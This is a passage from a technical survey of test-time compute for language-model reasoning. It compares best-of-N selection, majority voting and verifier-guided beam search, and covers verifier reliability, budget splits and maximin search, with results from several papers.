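With one sample, the verifier only does harm, because rejecting the solution leaves the system with no answer. With four, the choice of verifier hardly matters. At 16 samples, the better verifier solves nearly nine more problems than the worse one, whereas going from 16 samples to 256 with the worse one adds fewer than one. Almost all the loss is on the harder problems. With a 10% false acceptance rate, an accepted solution is right 97% of the time on the 50 easy problems, 50% on the middle group, and 8% on the hardest.

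The spread of difficulty also limits coverage. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average problem in that set 27% of the time. Ten tries would give 96% coverage if every problem were equally hard, but actual coverage is 61% because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Mixing in a second model, Google's Gemma-7B, added only 1.6 points, compared with about 5 if the two models' failures were independent. The models tend to fail on the same problems, and their success rates have a correlation of 0.80.

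If the system returns the highest-scoring solution instead, its maximum accuracy depends on how reliable the verifier's top scores are, which varies by subject. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* tested a score that combines many weaker verifiers. Picking the solution with the highest combined score got 86 to 93% right on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with about 81% for language models acting as judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same method got about 43% right, below the 46 to 49% from a single call to one judge.

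### More solutions or more checks of each

A verifier that writes out its reasoning can judge the same solution several times, and averaging the verdicts gives a more accurate score. Each of those critiques uses computation that could have produced more solutions. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, measured this trade-off. One model wrote the solutions and, in most of the experiments, a fine-tuned copy of it wrote the checks. For S solutions with V checks each, they counted the cost as

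C = S(1 + λV),

where λ is the length of a check relative to a solution. Majority voting has V = 0, so its cost is just S.

In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated up to 256 solutions to each of 128 competition problems, and a verifier checked each solution up to 32 times. The team had trained the verifier on critiques by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was given the reference solutions. The checks could be twice as long as the solutions, so λ was 2. One solution with 32 checks therefore takes as much computation as 65 unchecked solutions. The formula leaves out the computation for reading each solution before judging it, which slightly favours the verifier.

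When both methods had the same number of solutions, the verifier looked very efficient and matched majority voting with a quarter as many. At equal computation the order reversed. The verifier needed 8 times as much to match majority voting, and 128 times as much to beat the vote's best result by 3.8%. Other models and problem sets gave the same pattern:

| Model | Problems | Compute to match majority voting | Compute for the larger gain | Gain over majority voting |
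|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 8 times | 128 times | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AIME 2024 | 16 times | 256 times | almost double |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | MATH | 64 times | 512 times | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, not fine-tuned | MATH | 4 times | 64 times | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B, not fine-tuned | AIME 2025 | 4 times | 16 times | 2.5% |

Majority voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions in the main experiment, so a designer with enough computation to generate more has little reason to keep adding votes. With fewer solutions, step checking has to beat majority voting, and best-of-N with a written verifier may be too weak a comparison.

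Written checks helped most on hard problems, where the most common answer is often wrong. On the hardest level of MATH, the relative gain over majority voting was up to 30%. The quality of the checks also mattered. Singhi and colleagues needed at least 32 checks per solution in most cases, which suggests that single verdicts were noisy. The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter verifier reached the same accuracy as an untrained one with up to 16 times less computation. Newer models may verify better than these did, so the multiples in the table could well be smaller today. These results don't apply to a verifier that only returns a score. Montgomery and colleagues found that scoring can take so little computation that almost the entire budget could go to samples.

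Once the budget is large enough to make written checks worthwhile, the system has to split it between solutions and checks. Singhi and colleagues generated up to 128 solutions with up to 128 checks each, found the best split at every budget, and fitted curves to the results. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best number of solutions grew as C<sup>0.57</sup> and the best number of checks per solution as C<sup>0.39</sup>, where C is the budget. If the budget grows tenfold, the system should therefore write about 3.7 times as many solutions and check each one about 2.5 times as often. The exponents were 0.75 and 0.32 for Qwen-2.5-7B, and 0.69 and 0.43 for Llama-3.3-70B. For all three models, the best number of solutions grew faster than the best number of checks per solution, but the exponents differ enough that a designer shouldn't apply them to a new model without measuring.

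### When another opinion makes selection worse

Averaging repeated checks helps only if their errors differ. Suppose 60% of wrong solutions look convincing and fool a judge three times out of four, while the other 40% fool it one time in 20. A single call accepts 47% of wrong solutions. A majority vote over many calls accepts about 60%, because it accepts nearly all the convincing ones and almost none of the others. Suppose also that 40% of all solutions are correct, and that the judge always accepts 90% of these and always rejects the other 10%, so extra calls don't change its verdicts on them. The share of accepted solutions that are correct then falls from 56% with a single call to 50% with the majority vote.

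*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* gives a general condition for this. Let T<sub>k</sub> and F<sub>k</sub> be the shares of correct and wrong solutions that a majority of k calls accepts. Extra calls lower the ceiling exactly when F<sub>k</sub>/F<sub>1</sub> is larger than T<sub>k</sub>/T<sub>1</sub>, meaning that voting multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. False acceptances can therefore rise without lowering the ceiling if true acceptances rise by at least the same factor.

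The paper tested the condition on stored verdicts from eight language-model judges, picking a judge at random for each call. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Going from one call to nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a factor of 1.05, and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, a factor of 1.03. The condition barely held, and measured accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points in either direction. On GPQA, the judges' errors cancelled out more often. Nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised accuracy by 1.2 points with 4 solutions, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64.

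Those gains are for a fixed number of solutions, so they don't account for the compute the extra calls use. When each call used as much compute as a solution and the total budget was fixed, always making nine calls scored 1.7 points below the best choice on MATH-500 and 3.8 points below it on GPQA. Always making one call scored only 0.1 points below the best choice on MATH-500, but 2.6 points below it on GPQA.

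The paper instead proposes running a pilot before choosing how to spend the budget. The designer generates, say, 32 solutions to each of a sample of problems, labels them right or wrong, and records the verifier's verdicts. A statistical model fitted to these data estimates how difficulty varies, how often different generators fail on the same problems, and how often repeated verdicts make the same mistake. It then predicts the accuracy of every combination of generators, samples and verifier calls that fits the budget. On problems outside the pilot, the chosen combination scored 0.02 to 0.8 points below the best one in hindsight, while every fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one case. An adaptation of the exponents from Singhi and colleagues nearly matched the best combination on MATH-500 but fell 1.2 points short on GPQA.

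The predictions were sometimes poor. In one simulated test, the largest error in predicted accuracy averaged 11 points, yet the chosen combination was only half a point short of the best, because most of the error affected all combinations alike. The pilot has to resemble the system in use, because a verifier measured on one generator can be much less reliable on a stronger one. On a set of programming problems, the share of wrong programs that passed the basic tests ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o.

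### Dividing attempts among problems

Most experiments give every problem the same number of attempts, which is rarely the best use of a budget. After k attempts at a problem with success rate p, the value of one more is p(1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. In the 100-problem example, the easy problems need almost no attempts after the first few. The next attempt is worth more on a 10% problem than on a 1% problem until each has had 25 attempts. If the budget is too small to reach that point, little of it should go to the hardest problems.

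Many published methods instead give harder problems more attempts. In *Give Up to Get More*, Bae (2026) replayed stored samples to test how well this works when there is no verifier to stop sampling early. With an average of 16 attempts per problem, the best such rule achieved 93% of the possible gain over an even split for Llama-3-8B on easy school problems. For Pythia-1.4B, a much weaker model, on competition problems, it achieved none of the possible 8.4-point gain, even with the true success rates.

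With a perfect verifier, the system can also drop each problem once it is solved. Bae used a related model's past results to decide which problem to try next, and raised the share of competition problems that Pythia-1.4B solved from 14% to 27% with the same number of attempts. A false rejection rate of 20% did not reduce this gain, but a false acceptance rate of 2% removed about 40% of it, and 5% removed nearly all of it. At 5%, a problem the generator can't solve has a 56% chance of a false acceptance within 16 attempts, after which the system wrongly treats it as solved.

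Learned verifiers have trouble meeting that standard on hard problems. When Bae set several of them to accept only 1% of wrong solutions, they accepted only 2 to 15% of correct ones. Even at 15%, the generator has to write about seven correct solutions on average before the verifier accepts one. A stricter setting therefore raises the ceiling but makes it harder to reach on a limited budget, and it may be that neither a strict nor a lenient setting is practical on these problems.

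### Stopping early and checking in a better order

When the verifier only accepts or rejects, the system gains nothing by sampling after the first acceptance, because the first accepted solution is as likely to be right as any later one. On programming problems with real tests as the verifier, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* found that stopping at the first acceptance used 5 to 25% less of the budget for about the same accuracy. Using the saved budget on unsolved problems raised accuracy by about half a point.

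A graded verifier needs a different stopping rule because a later solution might score higher. In a master's thesis at TU Delft, *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Fact Checking with Large Language Models*, Prakash (2026) tested such a rule on two sets of factual claims. The model writes several lines of reasoning about whether a claim is true, and a verifier scores how sound each one is. The system stops early if the verdict seems settled based on those scores. Compared with always producing the full number of lines, this cut waiting time by 42.0% and estimated cost by 43.7%, with comparable accuracy.

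Prakash also reduced verifier calls by ordering the candidates first. A simple linear model, updated as the system runs, estimates how useful each line of reasoning will be, and the verifier starts with the most promising. Together with early stopping, this cut verifier calls by 44.5% on one set of claims and 53.7% on the other. Most of the reduction came from early stopping; ordering removed only a further 9.4% and 4.0% of the calls. Ordering helped more when the number of calls was tightly limited. Under that limit, it often beat checking candidates at random or in the order the model wrote them. A claim's verdict has only a few possible values, so it may settle sooner than the answer to an open-ended mathematics problem.

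### Reading the generator's internal states

Another way to save compute is to use a verifier that needs very little of it. A model computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token it writes, and these states carry some information about whether the model is going wrong. Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, trained a verifier of about 2 million parameters to read the hidden state at the end of each step and give the complete solution one score. They trained it on the generator's own solutions, marked right or wrong by their final answers. Like the cache-reading verifier of Kuang and colleagues, it avoids processing the text a second time, but it is far smaller.

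Li and Zhu compared the small verifier with a 7-billion-parameter PRM in best-of-8 selection, using four generators of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. On the school problems in GSM8K, the small verifier came close to the PRM with about 100,000 times fewer operations per solution. The PRM stayed ahead on harder problems, especially those from AIME. The saving in computation matters more when the generator is small. Assuming two operations per parameter per token, the PRM takes about four times as much computation to read a solution as a 1.7-billion-parameter generator takes to write it, so replacing the PRM cuts the total by about 80%. With the 14-billion-parameter generator, the cut is a third.

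Reducing the computation needed for each check doesn't help much if the savings only go toward more samples. Going from 8 solutions to 64 raised the small verifier's accuracy by at most 1.2 points on either GSM8K or MATH-500. Li and Zhu also tried signals that need no training, such as the solution's length or the probability the generator had assigned to its own text. The trained verifier was at most 2.4 points better than the best of these signals, chosen in hindsight for each generator and problem set, and in one case it was 1.6 points worse. This comparison favors the untrained signals, since a designer wouldn't know in advance which one to use, but it suggests that comparisons of step checking with best-of-N should also include these signals, which take almost no computation.

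For generators that deliberate at length before answering, the verifier ranked solutions better when it read only the final write-up. An intermediate step may contain a mistake that the model later corrects, which is a problem for any method that acts on partial solutions.

### Selecting an answer or solving the problem again

A verifier that solves the bakery problem itself will find a profit of $105 and can then pick sample A because the numbers match. The choice is correct, but the four samples contributed nothing, and asking the verifier for the answer would have taken less compute. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) separates the verifier's own solving from the contribution of the candidates in questions about long videos. Qwen3.5-27B, a model from Alibaba, gives eight answers to each multiple-choice question. A second model then watches the video and picks one, and in a separate run it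 answers without seeing the candidates. The difference in accuracy between the two runs is what the candidates add.

On Video-Holmes, a set of 1,837 questions, at least one of the eight answers was right 78.8% of the time, and majority voting got 58.9%. The verifiers are in order of their accuracy alone:

| Verifier | Accuracy alone | Accuracy when choosing | Added by the candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
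| Phi-3.5-Vision | 32.5% | 51.8% | 19.3 points |
| InternVL3-8B | 39.7% | 57.3% | 17.6 points |
| InternVL3-38B | 47.7% | 58.6% | 10.9 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1% | 62.0% | 7.9 points |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 59.4% | 61.9% | 2.5 points |

The weakest verifier gained the most from seeing the candidates but still did worse than a majority vote. Only the two strongest verifiers beat the vote, and Muse Spark 1.1, from Meta, was about as accurate as the vote without seeing any candidates. Some of the verifiers' apparent skill at selection came from giving answers that appeared in none of the candidates. With those answers excluded, GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over majority voting fell from 3.1 points to 1.8, a lead that could be due to chance given the number of comparisons.

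Results on two other sets of questions show that the headline gain can mislead. On TempCompass, Muse Spark beat majority voting by 7.9 points when choosing among the eight samples, but it was another 1.1 points more accurate when answering alone, so the samples were wasted. On VRBench, where the vote was already right 91% of the time, both strong verifiers lowered accuracy. *Selecting or Solving?* therefore recommends skipping the verifier if the vote is already near that level. Otherwise, the designer should try a clearly stronger verifier from a different model family, and use the vote or the verifier's own answer if selection doesn't beat them.

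The verifiers in these experiments saw only the candidates' final answers, so a mathematics verifier that reads the reasoning may gain more from the candidates. It should still be compared with solving the problem again using the same computation. In the experiments by Singhi and colleagues, the solver and the verifier were versions of the same model, so majority voting at equal computation already provides this comparison. When a large verifier guides a small generator, whether at each step or at the end, the equivalent control is to have the large model solve the problem itself with the same budget.

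## Head-to-head tests of best-of-N and step-guided search

A direct test of the two methods uses the same generator and verifier for both. The experimenter must also choose what else to hold equal, such as the number of solutions, tokens generated, verifier calls or FLOPs. Most published tests fix the number of solutions. This usually favours step-guided search, which calls the verifier more often and sometimes generates more text for the same number of finished solutions.

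### A test at equal numbers of solutions

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, compared best-of-N with two forms of step-guided search on 500 competition problems, using a version of Google's PaLM 2 as the generator. They first trained a PRM on the public step labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, but even best-of-N exploited its errors, probably because those labels were for another model's solutions. They then trained a PRM on their own generator's solutions. The generator wrote several continuations from each step of a sample solution, and each step's label was the share that reached the right answer. The PRM's score therefore estimates the value of a partial solution, meaning this generator's chance of finishing it correctly.

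For best-of-N, the system added up the scores of all solutions with the same final answer and returned the answer with the highest total. Beam search worked as in the bakery example, but on a larger scale. With a beam size of 64 and a beam width of 4, for instance, the system kept the best 16 of 64 partial solutions in each round. It stopped after at most 40 rounds and picked an answer by the same weighted total. In lookahead search, the generator also wrote up to k further steps before the PRM judged a step, and the PRM's score at the end of those steps became the score of the original step.

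Snell and colleagues compared the methods at equal budgets, from 4 to 256 solutions. They counted each solution from lookahead search as k + 1 solutions, where k is the number of steps it looks ahead, so with k = 3 a budget of 64 allows 16 solutions. The budget does not include the PRM's computation.

Beam search was clearly more accurate than best-of-N at small budgets, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and at large budgets it was often less accurate. Lookahead search generally did worst, even though its scores were based on more information.

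The results also depended on difficulty. The team sorted the problems into five equal groups by how often the generator solved them in 2,048 attempts. In the two easiest groups, beam search became less accurate as its budget grew, while best-of-N did not. Beam search was consistently better in the third and fourth groups, and no method made much progress on the hardest. Choosing the better method for each group nearly matched the accuracy of best-of-N with 64 solutions while using only 16. This comparison doesn't count the 2,048 attempts per problem used to estimate difficulty, so it shows the savings only if estimating difficulty took no compute.

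### How search exploits verifier errors

In that experiment, search produced some solutions that ended in repetitive steps with hardly any content and others that were only one or two steps long. The PRM gave both kinds high scores. Snell and colleagues suggest that the PRM is already mostly right on easy problems, so stronger selection mainly amplifies the superficial features it wrongly scores highly.

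A made-up example shows how that could happen. Suppose one wrong step in 100 has a feature that earns it a higher score than any right step. The table gives the chances that a round of candidates contains a right step and that it contains one of these overrated wrong steps.

| Chance that a new step is right | Candidates | At least one right step | At least one overrated wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
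| 80% | 4 | 99.8% | 0.8% |
| 80% | 16 | nearly 100% | 3.2% |
| 80% | 256 | nearly 100% | 40% |
| 20% | 4 | 59% | 3.2% |
| 20% | 16 | 97% | 12% |
| 20% | 256 | nearly 100% | 87% |

On the easy problem, four candidates almost always include a right step, so adding more only raises the chance of including an overrated one. On the harder problem, going from 4 candidates to 16 is worthwhile because it raises the chance of including a right step by 38 points and the chance of including an overrated one by 9, but going from 16 to 256 is not worthwhile.

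One overrated step among 64 candidates would do little damage in best-of-64, where it affects a single solution, but in beam search it can spread. If its continuations share the feature that caused the overrating, the step takes one of the 16 kept places in the first round, and its continuations take four in the second and all 16 in the third.

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, prove a more general version, in which every score contains random error. Adding candidates makes it more likely that at least one can still lead to the right answer, but also more likely that a hopeless one gets the highest score. A wider beam reduces this risk because several hopeless candidates would have to be overrated at once. The risk still accumulates over the steps, since the search never returns to a discarded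 path.

To measure how often search discards good paths, Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared the coverage of PRM-guided beam search with that of plain repeated sampling, using two 7-billion-parameter generators. Both methods produced the same number of finished solutions, but beam search considered eight candidates for every path it kept, so it generated far more text. With one finished solution, beam search's coverage on GSM8K was over 20 points higher. At 16 solutions it was behind, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points on GSM8K and nearly 30 on the harder MATH problems.

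The team then examined failed searches guided by a verifier that predicts the final outcome. In 77 to 89% of them, the search at some step had at least one candidate that could still reach the right answer but dropped all such candidates. Measuring coverage favors repeated sampling, though, because a user still needs a verifier to find the right solution among the 32, and search is supposed to concentrate its samples. The results show that search discards many right paths, but not that best-of-32 would have returned more right answers.

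### The same test with other generators and verifiers

Which method does better depends on the models. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared the methods using ten generators of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and seven PRMs, again at equal numbers of solutions. They also tested diverse verifier tree search, a variant that divides the budget among independent beam searches so that one overrated path can't displace all the others.

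Step-guided search was better for small generators and best-of-N for large ones. Below 7 billion parameters, best-of-N was better on problems that the generator solved at least half the time, and beam search was better on harder ones. Between 7 and 32 billion, the divided search did well on easy and medium problems and beam search on hard ones. At 72 billion, best-of-N was best at every level of difficulty. Liu and colleagues say this is because strong models can reason well without a verifier choosing each step. There was also less to gain with the largest generator, where the best combination of method and PRM raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 87.2% with majority voting to 91.8%, compared with a rise from 47.2% to 76.4% for the smallest.

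The choice of PRM could reverse the result for a single generator. With Llama-3.1-8B, search improved steadily as the budget grew under two families of PRMs, Skywork and Qwen2.5-Math. Under two others, Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow, search did worse than majority voting, and best-of-N was usually the best option. Liu and colleagues attribute this to PRMs scoring text unlike their training data. A bad score in best-of-N affects only the final choice, while in search it also affects what the generator writes next.

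The choice of PRM also affects how many tokens a beam search generates, so two searches with the same N can use different amounts of compute. With the same generator and the same N, two PRMs from the same developer led to token counts that differed by a factor of nearly two. The PRM that led to longer solutions had been trained on longer ones, which averaged 333 tokens, compared with 237 for the other PRM.

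### Twenty-three sets of problems

Most tests use two or three sets of problems, which makes it hard to tell a real difference from luck. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) used 23 sets, ranging from school arithmetic to competition mathematics. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the generator and the PRM its developers released for it as the verifier. They did not hold compute equal across methods, but they reported how much text each method generated.

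Best-of-8 returned the solution whose last step had the highest score. Greedy search kept only the best of six candidates at each step, while beam search kept four partial solutions and wrote six continuations of each. Monte Carlo tree search repeatedly picked a promising partial solution, added a step, wrote the solution out to the end and scored the result with the PRM. It then used that score to update the averages of all the steps on the path.

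| Method | Mean accuracy | p-value against best-of-8 | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 72.7% | – | 82 million |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 0.19 | 210 million |
| Greedy search | 71.6% | 0.04 | 56 million |
| Majority voting, 8 solutions | 71.4% | 0.01 | 82 million |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 0.99 | 894 million |
| Coverage, 8 solutions | 79.8% | – | 82 million |

The p-values come from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two methods set by set and ranks the differences by size. At the usual threshold of 0.05, best-of-8 was significantly better than majority voting and greedy search, but not significantly better than beam search or tree search. The accuracy of these last two may still differ from that of best-of-8, since a test on 23 sets could easily miss a difference of a point in either direction. But both were less efficient. Beam search generated about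 two and a half times as many tokens as best-of-8, and tree search about eleven times as many, without a measurable gain in accuracy. With the tokens that beam search used, best-of-N could have generated about 20 solutions instead of eight.

Tree search has the lowest average accuracy of the methods in the table but also the p-value closest to 1. This is because one set of science questions, on which it scored 31.7% and best-of-8 scored 74.0%, lowers its average but counts as only one of the 23 differences in the test. Without that set, tree search averages 73.0% and best-of-8 72.6%. Tree search was also the most accurate method on six sets, more than any other method. It uses only the scores of finished solutions, so its good results are no evidence that judging unfinished ones helps.

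Greedy search was the only method in the table that used fewer tokens than best-of-8. It used about a third fewer, and its accuracy was 1.1 points lower. Raising the number of candidates per step from 6 to 20 more than tripled the tokens and lowered accuracy to 71.2%. The paper also introduced a method that keeps sampling candidates for a step until the expected improvement in score no longer justifies the extra computation. It reached 71.4%, significantly below best-of-8, so finding steps with higher scores did not lead to more correct answers.

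How best-of-8 combined the step scores mattered more than the choice between best-of-8 and beam search. Using the last score, the average, the lowest or the product gave 72.0 to 72.7%. Using the highest gave 68.8%, and the sum, which favours long solutions, gave 67.6%. Compared with either of those two weaker versions, beam search would have looked three or four points better than best-of-N.

Coverage was 7.1 points above best-of-8, so the PRM failed to select some correct solutions even when it scored them in full. Its scores were even less reliable for early steps, and Cinquin and colleagues attribute the failure of search to this. They tested one generator with one PRM and expect the result to hold for PRMs with similar weaknesses. The result shouldn't be extended to every verifier, because the outcome varied so much between PRMs in the experiments by Liu and colleagues.

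### A penalty for keeping similar partial solutions

If search fails because it pursues overrated paths, a different rule for choosing among them might help even with the same PRM. Joo and Klabjan propose such a rule, which they call maximin search. They tested it with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini as generators and a PRM of 1.5 billion parameters. All methods could follow at most N solutions at once, with the same limit on the length of each. The results on MATH-500 were:

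| Generator | N | Beam search, no verifier | Best-of-N | Beam search with PRM | Maximin search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 16 | 53.6% | 63.4% | 63.2% | 63.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64 | 53.0% | 65.8% | 66.4% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16 | 72.2% | 75.2% | 72.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 64 | 75.2% | 76.8% | 76.6% | 78.8% |

The largest gap, 53.0% for beam search against 65.8% for best-of-N, measures the value of having a PRM, because that beam search had no verifier and kept the partial solutions to which the generator assigned the highest probability. With the PRM, beam search reached 66.4%, slightly above best-of-N. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) isolates the same effect by changing only how beam search scores partial solutions. When the scores were the generator's own probabilities, widening the beam to four either left accuracy unchanged or lowered it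 by up to 5.4 points, depending on the generator. When the scores came from a PRM, the same change raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points.

Joo and Klabjan compared best-of-N with PRM-guided beam search on 16 combinations of generator, problem set and budget. Best-of-N was ahead in nine, beam search was ahead in five, and two were ties. Beam search lost most clearly with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at N = 16, where it trailed best-of-N by 2.8 points.

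Maximin search differs from ordinary beam search only in how it chooses which partial solutions to keep. In the bakery problem, suppose the system must keep two paths after step 4. C and D both leave out the half price, but the PRM fails to detect this error and scores them 0.90 and 0.88, while the correct sample A gets 0.80. Ordinary beam search keeps C and D and discards A.

Maximin search first measures how similar the partial solutions are. It takes the PRM's hidden state for each one and turns the angle between any two of them into a number from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical. C and D make the same mistake in almost the same words, so their similarity might be 0.95, while A's similarity to each of them might be 0.10. The system then looks for the set of paths with the highest value of

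(sum of scores) − B × √(sum of similarities).

The second sum runs over all ordered pairs in the set and includes each path's similarity to itself, which is 1. B, here 0.3, sets the strength of the penalty. For C and D, the similarities add up to 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.95 = 3.9, so the penalty is 0.59, leaving 1.78 − 0.59 = 1.19. For C and A, they add up to 2.2, so the penalty is 0.44, leaving 1.70 − 0.44 = 1.26. The system keeps C and A, so the correct path goes on to the next round.

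The formula includes a penalty because a PRM tends to make similar errors on similar texts. If C is overrated, D probably is too, so keeping both means relying on the same judgement twice. Joo and Klabjan assume that the errors vary smoothly between similar texts, within a limit set by B. They prove that the penalty then equals the largest possible total error in the chosen set's scores. The system therefore picks the set whose true total is highest in the worst case, and the name refers to this maximum of a minimum. When the PRM is right about a group of similar paths, the rule drops a good path to keep a different, worse one.

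In practice nobody knows the size of the PRM's errors, so the system estimates B heuristically in each round from how much the step scores vary within a partial solution. On a sample of 100 problems, this gave 79% accuracy, compared with 71% to 78% for four fixed values of B and 76% for beam search without the penalty. The system can't compare every possible set of 16 paths chosen from 64, because there are almost 500 trillion. Instead, it builds a set one path at a time and then swaps single paths in and out as long as the result improves. This added about 0.3% to the running time.

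With the penalty, search beat best-of-N in all four rows of the table, by 0.4 to 4.4 points. The paper's headline figure, an average improvement of 17 to 35% over PRM-guided beam search, is larger because it is a relative gain, which low starting scores inflate. On AIME, a US school competition with 30 problems in each set, one problem is worth 3.3 points, and a rise from 4.4% to 8.9% counts as a doubling. The comparison also omits majority voting and weighted voting, which use the same N solutions and could each be stronger than picking the highest-scoring solution.

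### What separates the tests

One difference is what the verifier's score predicts. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, a generator of 1.5 billion parameters worked with two versions of a 7-billion-parameter PRM. One scored whether a step was correct, and the other predicted whether the solution would end in the right answer. Beam search ran five paths with five candidates each, and weighted voting used 25 complete solutions and the step-correctness scores. The accuracies are averages over five sets of problems in mathematics, science, common sense and logic:

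| Method | Mean accuracy | FLOPs per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Single solution | 47.9% | 2 trillion |
| Weighted voting, 25 solutions | 59.4% | 253 trillion |
| Beam search on step correctness | 46.0% | 339 trillion |
| Beam search on predicted outcome | 58.7% | 211 trillion |

Beam search on step correctness did worse than a single unchecked solution, despite using about 160 times the computation, because a step can be correct without bringing the solution closer. In one failure, the problem defined a sequence in which each term is twice the previous one plus one, and asked how many related numbers could all be prime. The search kept writing out further terms, up to the twenty-first, and these correct but unhelpful steps scored 0.999 or higher. When beam search scored steps by predicted outcome instead, it nearly matched weighted voting and used 16% fewer FLOPs.

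The PRM's training data matter too. The PRM was trained on mathematics problems, and on MATH even the search on step correctness reached 77.4%, compared with 80.5% for weighted voting. On science questions, the search reached 44.8% and weighted voting 67.0%. In smaller trials, *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* found that beam search stayed competitive on MATH as its budget grew, but lost accuracy on science questions beyond about three paths with three candidates each.

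The verifier's training data were also decisive in a test that favours search. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a small DeepSeek model that reasons at length before answering. They trained an outcome-predicting verifier on 2.5 million of the model's continuations and had it score each block of 4,096 tokens. With a budget of 256 solutions on four competitions, search reached 45.7% and weighted voting with the same verifier 43.2%. With either of two existing PRMs as the verifier, search led by only 0.4 points. Scoring at such long intervals took less than 1% of the generator's computation, so equal budgets here mean nearly equal FLOPs, which is unusual among these tests. The 2.5-point lead is small, however, amounting to three of the competitions' 120 problems.

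Tests also differ in how the search chooses its final answer. Wang and colleagues found that a weighted vote among the finished paths was much better than taking the path with the highest score. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, a simple majority vote among the five finished paths raised beam search guided by step correctness from 46.0% to 57.0%, and search guided by predicted outcome from 58.7% to 60.7%. That 60.7% beats weighted voting's 59.4%, but weighted voting reaches 61.1% if it scores each solution by its weakest step instead of the product of all steps. Changing only the final voting or scoring rule can therefore change which method wins.

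The searches that did best also did not always choose the highest-scoring options. The paper's own method accepts a proposed step at random, with a probability that rises with the step's score. It averaged 63.1%, 2.0 points above the best weighted vote, using about 15% more FLOPs. Using both scores at once gave it an advantage, but beam search with both scores and a final vote reached only 60.8%. Maximin search and the divided search that Liu and colleagues tested limit the influence of high scores in other ways.

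There is less evidence from outside mathematics. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a language model acting as judge scored open-ended answers against a list of criteria. Best-of-N improved steadily with more samples. Beam search also improved with a larger budget, but with Llama-3.1-8B on science questions it did worse than a single answer generated without search.

Finally, the way a test measures compute can favour either method. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) held verifier calls equal at 64, and beam search won by 51.8% to 42.4%. Cinquin and colleagues let beam search generate two and a half times as much text, and it still didn't win. No test that reports FLOPs or comes close to equalising them shows ordinary beam search more than about three points ahead of a well-chosen weighted vote.

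## Experiments that vary how often the verifier is called

Beam search calls the verifier after every step, and best-of-N calls it once per solution, but a system could also call it every two, three or four steps. In the simple model of stepwise rejection with a perfect verifier, one of these intermediate intervals took the least total effort. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on real models in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*. Their method, Variable Granularity Search, treats beam search and best-of-N as the two ends of one scale.

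They argue for checking less often partly because the verifier's score usually changes little over a few steps. With an 8-billion-parameter PRM, scores two steps apart differed by less than 1% of the score range more than half the time. Many checks therefore add almost no new information. But checking is meant to catch the minority of steps where the score falls, and a score can also stay flat because the verifier has missed a mistake.

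### One cycle of the search

The method has three settings. B<sub>1</sub> is the number of partial solutions the system keeps after a check, B<sub>2</sub> is the number of alternative next steps the generator writes for each of them, and g is the checking interval. The search begins with B<sub>1</sub> × B<sub>2</sub> versions of the first step and then repeats a cycle:

1. Verify: the verifier scores all B<sub>1</sub> × B<sub>2</sub> partial solutions.
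2. Select: the system keeps the B<sub>1</sub> with the highest scores.
3. Extend: the generator adds g − 1 steps to each, with no alternatives and no checks.
4. Branch: the generator writes B<sub>2</sub> alternatives for the step after that.

With g = 1 there is nothing to extend, so the method is ordinary beam search. With g = 3 and a solution of 12 steps, the verifier runs after steps 1, 4, 7 and 10. When it runs after step 4, it also reads steps 2 and 3, so a path with a mistake there can be dropped in favor of another, but the generator has written only one version of those steps for each path. Chen and colleagues decided against having the generator write every alternative three steps long because that resembles lookahead search, which did worst in the experiments by Snell and colleagues.

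Suppose a solution has L steps of T tokens each, the generator has P<sub>g</sub> parameters and the verifier has P<sub>v</sub>. The method then uses

2 × B<sub>1</sub> × (L/g) × [T(g − 1 + B<sub>2</sub>)P<sub>g</sub> + αB<sub>2</sub>P<sub>v</sub>] FLOPs.

L/g is the number of cycles. The first term in the brackets covers writing and the second covers checking. α is the number of tokens counted per verifier call, which Chen and colleagues set to 1 because a scoring verifier outputs a single number.

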